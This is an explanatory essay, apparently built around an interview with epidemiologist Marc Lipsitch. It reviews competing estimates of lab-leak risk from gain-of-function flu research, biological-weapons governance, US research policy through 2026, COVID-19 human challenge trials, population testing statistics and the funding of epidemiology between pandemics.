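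Lipsitch's main objection, though, is about opportunity cost. He and Inglesby argue that funders should compare these experiments with the next best use of the same resources, as they do with any other grant. Talking to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in May 2026, Lipsitch said that researchers could study individual parts of a flu virus without making a whole virus that spreads, and get "some large proportion of the information with none of the risk". He also described a study he published with a student, which found that discovering a dangerous virus in wild animals rarely leads to a vaccine. Development usually begins in earnest only after a large human outbreak, especially one that affects wealthy people in the West, or when officials fear bioterrorism. As he acknowledged, the study was about viruses found in nature, so it is only indirect evidence about viruses made in laboratories,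 but it suggests that vaccine development is not held back by a lack of early knowledge about threats.

The safer experiments don't answer every question, and Lipsitch doesn't claim that they do. To find out whether a particular combination of mutations lets a whole virus spread, researchers may have to make that virus. He argues that the answer isn't valuable enough to justify the danger, a judgement that depends on how large the danger is.

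### Fouchier's estimate

In January 2015, Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident reports and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people far less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure for a pandemic is about 40 million times larger than that. Most of the gap comes from a handful of adjustments, to which Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, responded one by one:

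| Input | Fouchier's adjustment | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accident record | None of the four infections involved a virus, so he counts fewer than one, which divides the risk by at least 4 | The reports don't show that virus laboratories are safer, and viral infections have happened in other countries |
| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | Divides by 10 | The number is arbitrary |
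| Vaccines and antiviral drugs that prevent infection | Divides by 14 | The accident record already includes many protected workers |
| Vaccines and drugs that make an infected worker less contagious | Divides by 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if they work at all |
| Quarantine | Divides by 100 | Useless if nobody notices the infection |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Divides by 2 | Nobody can know this before the experiment |

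The two divisions by 100 matter most. Fouchier assumes that quarantine would reduce a worker's contacts from about a hundred to one or none. But a modelling study that both sides cite put the chance of an infection going undetected at roughly 5% to 15%. If 5% of infections go undetected, even perfect quarantine can reduce the risk by a factor of 20 at most.

Fouchier also multiplies his safeguards together as if each would still work when the others failed. In all three of the CDC accidents that made the news in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. A mistake like that bypasses sealed cabinets, vaccinations and quarantine all at once, because the people who receive the material have no reason to take precautions. Lipsitch told Mounk that nearly all leaks come from human error of this sort rather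 than equipment failure.

The last row of the table creates a different problem for Fouchier. If the ferret strains would spread poorly in people, they are less dangerous but also a worse guide to which natural strains threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that three out of four such strains are harmless to humans. The risk would then fall by three quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

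Fouchier is right that an average over many laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at one with unusually good safeguards, and his critics agree that an assessment should give some credit for these. But this argument supports his own laboratory more than the field. Klotz (2015), who had made his own estimates of the risk, thought it highly unlikely that all 30 laboratories in his calculation were as careful as Fouchier's. Fouchier wanted the research to restart only in places with comparable precautions.

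The US government commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It estimated the risk from all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, the range from which Millett and Snyder-Beattie started. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a single laboratory, but its low end is still hundreds of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure for his own. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for more basic research on laboratory safety.

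Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, doubted that any calculation would settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about the numbers. He preferred experiments designed so that there is nothing dangerous to escape, and noted that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other ferret study, accepted that some of the research could use safer techniques. That preference seems sensible, but the estimates are still useful. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate were a hundred times too high, each laboratory-year would still cause 17 expected deaths. The risk is negligible only if something close to Fouchier's figure is right, and the evidence for that is poor.

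### Biological weapons

When Wiblin said that weapons programmes still seemed different, because the people behind them may be trying to make a disease more dangerous, Lipsitch answered much as he had before. He said that anything that helps against a catastrophic attack will help even more against a smaller but still gigantic one, because it is more likely to work and to be needed.

This is convincing for measures that begin after a release, since a vaccine factory is useful whatever caused the epidemic. It is less convincing for prevention. Lipsitch is right that an agreement that stops a government from developing a weapon isn't only for the worst cases, because it prevents small attacks as well as large ones. But it does nothing about a virus that jumps from an animal to a person, so someone preparing for another natural COVID-19 would have no reason to work on arms control. Wiblin had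 suggested that the real division might be between natural and human-caused pandemics, and for weapons that works better than a division by size.

Biological weapons are also harder to govern than risky research. A scientist who makes a dangerous virus by accident, or to study it, wants to contain it, whereas an attacker wants to release it and can choose a time and place where it will do the most harm. Many governments would avoid a contagious weapon because it could infect their own people, but the Soviet Union still produced smallpox for use in war.

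Lipsitch and Inglesby could estimate the risk of laboratory accidents because laboratories report some of them. Nobody has a comparable record for secret weapons programmes, so *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the accident risk as clear but small and the weapons risk as hard to quantify.

The main treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, does little to reduce the secrecy. In force since 1975, it bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors or other formal system for verifying that members comply. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Negotiators spent years on a verification system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch violators. Violations are hard to detect because much of the equipment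 for making a weapon also has ordinary uses in medicine and industry. Rules on research funding can't fill the gap, because they don't reach weapons programmes that governments run in secret.

The two problems overlap when scientists publish their results. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted any risk assessment to consider that someone might steal an enhanced virus or recreate it from a paper, and they pointed out that published knowledge stays available forever. Restrictions on risky research may therefore also make weapons slightly harder to build.

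### American policy since 2014

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause, which they said affected 18 of more than 250 projects on these viruses at the National Institutes of Health. They also asked officials to clarify its limits quickly, so that useful flu research it had affected could continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such projects case by case.

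A broader policy followed in May 2024. Lipsitch told Mounk that it was very good but had the same weakness as most American rules on the subject, because the federal government finds it much harder to regulate research it does not fund. In May 2025, President Trump replaced that approach with an executive order directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a stricter policy. Lipsitch said he would have given the order about 95% if it had come from any other administration. He worried about how this one would use it, and he thinks that worry proved justified, because officials went on to stop studies that no reasonable person would expect to cause a pandemic.

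The new policy came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment and appears to cover all pathogens, while earlier rules covered only a limited list, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. An independent board will review proposals that might fall under the ban, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also has the White House convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* says the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026 and quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's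 response to future outbreaks.

One of the banned subjects is mirror life, which includes mirror bacteria. General rules on dangerous research can evidently cover the most extreme dangers too, once somebody has studied them and warned others about them.

Lipsitch told the reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so pausing that work does little to prevent another COVID-19 or anything worse.

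## The preparations Lipsitch asked for, and what became of them

Rules on dangerous research can prevent only some pandemics, and Lipsitch spent far more of the interview on how to respond to the rest. He wanted researchers to have the option of infecting volunteers to test vaccines, governments to test random samples of the population, and funders to support epidemiologists between emergencies as well as during them.

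### Human challenge trials

Researchers normally test a vaccine by giving it to one large group of people and a placebo to another, then waiting to see who catches the disease. The wait can be long, because most participants are never exposed to the virus and many take care to avoid it. In a human challenge trial, researchers expose every volunteer on purpose, so they need far fewer people and much less time.

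At the end of March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed such a trial for COVID-19. Researchers would first infect a few unvaccinated volunteers to find a dose that infects most people without making them sicker than natural infection does. They would then give about 100 other volunteers, aged 20 to 45, either a vaccine or a placebo, allow time for immunity to develop, expose all of them to the virus, and compare the two groups. If the vaccine worked, they would give it to at least 3,000 more people, including the elderly and chronically ill, and watch for side effects for several months. The challenge trial would replace the slow measurement of how well a vaccine works, but not the safety check.

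Rough arithmetic shows why 100 volunteers might be enough. If a dose infects 53% of unvaccinated people, a placebo group of 50 will produce 26 or 27 infections within about two weeks. In an ordinary trial where 1% of unvaccinated participants catch the virus, the placebo group would need about 2,650 people to produce as many. But a vaccine that protects the healthy young adults in such a small trial from a measured dose may not protect older people from everyday exposure. Eyal and colleagues planned to compare the immune responses of different age groups and to keep checking after the vaccine came into use.

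Lipsitch compared the volunteers to people who join the army, the police or the fire service, and to doctors who had started their residencies early to help with COVID-19. These people don't know exactly what risk they are taking, but society lets them take it because the work is valuable and they have agreed to it. Wiblin added that a supermarket cashier probably ran a greater risk for a less important purpose.

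Lipsitch respected several of the objections to challenge trials. One was that researchers have a long history of experimenting on people who had not agreed or could not refuse. Radiolab (2020) recounts a case from the 1940s, in which the US Army and the University of Chicago tested malaria drugs on prisoners. He also called doctors' reluctance to infect anyone admirable, and thought it mostly a good thing that they find it hard to set aside their duties to patients when they act as researchers. Some volunteers in a well-designed challenge trial will almost certainly catch the virus, whereas a cashier only might. People tend to judge near-certain harm to a specific person more severely than the same amount of harm spread across many people.

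The virologist Angela Rasmussen raised a different objection in a discussion with Lipsitch on a New Yorker podcast. She thought scientists knew too little about the virus for anyone to give informed consent. Researchers who infect volunteers with typhoid can draw on decades of study and cure them with antibiotics, as *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* points out, but COVID-19 researchers had neither decades of study nor a cure. The comparison with soldiers only partly answers her objection. Recruits can't know their own fate, but armies have long experience of what war does to people, while in spring 2020 nobody knew how the virus affected people after a year.

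Eyal and colleagues argued that the added risk could be small or even negative. The volunteers would be young and healthy, they would get excellent care, and the vaccine might protect some of them. They would also come from places where they were likely to catch the virus anyway. Lipsitch told Wiblin that he had no special desire for challenge trials to happen, and that he expected them only if the virus became too rare for a quick ordinary trial. That is in some tension with the argument that volunteers would probably catch the virus anyway, because where the virus is rare, they are less likely to catch it outside the trial, and the trial adds more to their risk.

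After the paper came out, Josh Morrison, Sophie Rose and others founded 1Day Sooner to campaign for challenge trials, and by the time of the interview about 20,000 people had volunteered. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* reports that in October 2020 the group published an open letter to the British health authorities with more than 100 signatories, 15 of them Nobel laureates, and that the British government supported the first study with over $45 million.

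Imperial College London led that study. *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, by Killingley, Mann and colleagues, describes its cautious start. The team put drops containing a small dose of virus into the noses of three volunteers, then seven more, and gave an antiviral drug to those who became infected. After an independent committee judged the drug unnecessary, the team exposed another 26 volunteers without giving it. Each volunteer spent at least two weeks alone in a sealed room under constant medical supervision.

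The final version of the paper, *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, covers 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. Two had developed antibodies before the experiment, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. None had a serious adverse event, and 16 of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms. But 15 lost some or all of their sense of smell or found it distorted, and the earlier version lists five who still had trouble after six months. The study supports the claim that careful selection keeps the risk low, but the smell problems were a significant harm for some volunteers, and 18 infections are too few to rule out rare severe complications.

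The Imperial study did not speed up the first vaccines. The team was looking for a suitable dose of virus and did not test a vaccine. The volunteers started between 6 March and 8 July 2021, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, and Britain had been vaccinating people since December 2020. Morrison himself told the podcast Clearer Thinking that challenge studies had come too late to make a real difference to the first generation of vaccines. Wagstaffe, Ascough and Openshaw (2025), in *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, call the Imperial study the only one set up and run during a pandemic.

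Eyal and colleagues had expected the preparatory work to take several weeks, but enrolling the volunteers for it took four months. In *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, Christopher Chiu, who led the study, dates the government's decision to commission it to early 2020. The philosopher Evans (2020) had warned in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that infecting people is justified only if there is some real expectation of a faster vaccine, not just the possibility of one. He was right to press the point in the case of the first COVID-19 vaccines. An earlier start might have changed the result, which is an argument for building the facilities before the next pandemic. Wagstaffe and colleagues mention plans for a facility in Liverpool.

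Lipsitch was right that challenge trials are most needed when infections are rare, but wrong about when they would happen. In 2020 some researchers worried that lockdowns would leave too few infections to test vaccines, but the virus remained common enough for ordinary trials to succeed. Britain still went ahead with challenge trials, to study the disease and prepare for testing later vaccines. His remark fits Zika and paratyphoid better. The Zika outbreak in the Americas faded before anybody could run a large vaccine trial, so a team at Johns Hopkins developed a challenge model. An ordinary trial of a paratyphoid vaccine would need more than 100,000 participants, and researchers in Britain are using a challenge trial instead.

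Challenge trials also fit poorly with Lipsitch's claim that investments against COVID-like pandemics help equally against extreme ones. They are defensible for COVID-19 because it rarely kills healthy young adults. If a disease killed half the people it infected, whatever their age, a challenge trial would be very hard to justify without a reliable cure.

### Random testing

Wiblin found it "kind of crazy" that governments had shut down their economies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a day, without testing a random sample of people to see how far the virus had spread. Tests were scarce, and doctors wanted them for their own patients. Lipsitch agreed that health authorities should have set some aside, as he and two colleagues had argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that winter. But he doubted that a random survey in February 2020 would have settled much.

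Suppose, for illustration, that 0.01% of Americans, or about 33,000 people, had the virus then. Virus tests on 5,000 randomly chosen people would find half a case on average and would have a 61% chance of finding none. Lipsitch worried that officials might then decide the country was safe while clusters were growing in several cities.

Even so, a survey that found no infections would have been useful. If 5,000 accurate tests are all negative, the share of people infected is very probably below 0.06%. That would have helped with Wiblin's other concern, the long argument over whether the virus was fairly harmless because huge numbers of people had already had it. Virus tests miss people who have recovered, but in a fast-growing epidemic most infections are recent. Repeating the survey would have been better still. If infections doubled every three days, 5,000 tests three weeks later would find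 about 64 cases.

Antibody tests do pick up past infections, but they have a different problem when few people have been infected. Take another illustrative survey, of 10,000 people, 1% of whom have had the virus. The test detects 90% of past infections and correctly clears 98% of everyone else:

| | People | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Previously infected | 100 | 90 |
| Never infected | 9,900 | 198 |
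| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

More than two thirds of the positives are false, so the survey seems to show that 2.9% of people have been infected. Dividing deaths by that number would make the virus look about a third as deadly as it is. Statisticians can correct for this if they know exactly how often the test is wrong, but a small error in that rate changes the estimate a lot. If they believe the test is negative for 98% of uninfected people and the true figure is 97.5%, their corrected estimate will be 1.6% instead of 1%. The problem mostly disappears once 20% of people have been infected, because true positives then outnumber false ones by more than ten to one.

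Lipsitch thought choosing whom to test was harder than supplying the tests. Few people enjoy a deep nasal swab or a finger prick, and those who suspect they have had the disease are more eager to find out, which inflates the estimate of how many people have had it. He wanted a system, ready in advance, that could reach 10,000 or 100,000 people regardless of what they believed about their own health. Wiblin suggested paying each of them $100. For 10,000 people that comes to $1 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of a lockdown.

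Spain had just managed something like this. Lipsitch said its government put the statistics agency in charge, and staff pursued the people on their list until they agreed to a home appointment. He thought the American Community Survey, run by the census authorities, would be an excellent basis for a similar US effort, but called it very slow-moving. The CDC would normally have led the work, but the US government had sidelined the agency.

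Americans still follow epidemics mostly by indirect signs. The epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers tracks the share of doctor and emergency visits due to a disease, the share of tests that come back positive, and the amount of virus in wastewater. In mid-November 2026, Rivers (2026) reported in *Outbreak Outlook* that flu was rising in all four regions of the country and was far ahead of the previous season. These figures are good indicators of an epidemic's direction, and wastewater data include even people who never see a doctor. But none of them gives the share of the population that has been infected, the number missing in 2020.

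### A community between pandemics

Lipsitch had just written an article on long-term preparedness with Bryan Grenfell of Princeton and Betz Halloran of the University of Washington. They argued that epidemiologists could respond to COVID-19 only because funders had spent years building a community of people who knew each other and had worked on other diseases. The people who became COVID-19 experts had been studying dengue, cholera, malaria and seasonal flu, and they brought their methods and software with them. President Trump had said that the government could reduce the CDC and hire people back when it needed them. Lipsitch thought this was an exaggerated form of a common mistake. It was a mistake, in his view, because the most inventive researchers will not stay in a field that lets them work only on emergencies.

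He said three programmes that had built this community had all lost funding in the previous two or three years. MIDAS had supported research centres around the country. RAPIDD, run by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, had linked research groups through scientists who had recently finished their doctorates. A summer institute taught advanced methods that no single university had enough students to justify teaching, though Lipsitch thought it might have found a way to continue. He and his co-authors had each led one of these programmes or a centre within them, so they were defending their own projects. But the work of Lipsitch's group also supports their argument. Its MIDAS money was not tied to a narrow question, so the group could start work on yellow fever as soon as an outbreak began in Angola, and later on COVID-19.

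An ordinary government grant would not have allowed that. By his account, a researcher usually applies, is rejected six months later, applies again, and gets the money about 15 months after starting. By the second year of the grant, the researcher is working on what seemed like the best idea two years earlier. This delay is a nuisance in any science, but it matters more in infectious disease, where the most urgent problem can change from month to month.

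Lipsitch wanted funders to decide faster and to give groups with a long record of good work more freedom, judging the direction of their research rather than the details of one project. He recognised that funders who back people they already admire tend to favour insiders, and his colleague Caroline Buckee had just published an article about the sexism she had experienced during the COVID-19 response. He therefore preferred funding groups to funding supposed geniuses, and wanted strong safeguards and a continuing role for ordinary project grants. But he did not say what the safeguards would be. A group also needs money before it can build up a record, so a scheme like his would need a separate way for newcomers to get funding.

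Some members of Congress had proposed a national centre for forecasting infectious disease. Lipsitch was wary of relying on one, because some of the most innovative researchers can't tolerate being government employees. He preferred the arrangement in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, where many scientists work for a university and a public health agency at once.

AONL's *CDC to open disease forecasting center* (2021) reported that the CDC announced a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics in August 2021, paid for by that year's pandemic relief law. Lipsitch became its director of science while remaining a professor at Harvard, an arrangement much like the joint posts he had recommended. He told The Harvard Crimson in 2022 that his job was to help officials understand which scenarios were most important to plan for. His group also began publishing technical reports on developing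 outbreaks, which marked the uncertainties and included data that anyone could download for free.

The centre went on to fund a network in which universities and companies develop tools with state and local health departments, as CleanLink's *CDC Allocates Funding for Enhanced Disease Response Network* describes. The academics' role is mainly to build things that officials can use. Lipsitch considered it just as necessary for academics to be free to spend years on cholera because it interests them, and the network does not give them that freedom.

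The centre has survived layoff notices and federal cuts. In October 2025 the government sent the notices to more than 1,000 CDC employees, about 20 of them at the centre, according to Newsday. It withdrew them in November, Consultant360 reports. In January 2026, Lipsitch told Stanford Medicine that federal cuts had affected the centre but that it was "still doing great work" and had support from both parties. He is not a neutral judge, but other people do use its work. In September, Rivers cited its estimate that COVID-19 was stable or declining in 15 states as one reason to think the summer wave had peaked.

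The CDC still collects weekly flu forecasts from universities, companies and government teams, according to its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). In October 2026 it launched a website with local forecasts, which it says can identify a state's peak two to three weeks earlier than its previous methods, as WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reports. But the agency has lost 30% of its workforce and is hiring more slowly than other health agencies, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). Forecasts are of little use without enough people to act on them, and the cuts resemble the policy of hiring people back later, which Lipsitch criticised in 2020.

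### Career advice

Lipsitch advised listeners to look for overlap between "useful and fun", and not to do something only because they thought it would save the world. He said that nobody can predict which skills the next crisis will need, and that people do better work when they enjoy it. He admitted that he used to feel more guilty about working on what interested him.

80,000 Hours usually starts instead by ranking the world's problems. According to its outline, its episode with Lewis covers the arguments for and against working on GCBRs and how listeners can tell whether they are suited to it. In practice the two approaches may lead to similar results, since 80,000 Hours cares about personal fit and Lipsitch was talking to people who already wanted to be useful.

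His point about prediction is a good reason not to specialise too narrowly within infectious disease, because someone who studied dengue for its own sake could switch to COVID-19 in a week. It is a weaker reason to ignore the differences between whole fields, since some are far more likely than others to matter in a catastrophe. Following their interests can also lead people towards dangerous work, as it did some of the scientists who later warned about mirror bacteria.
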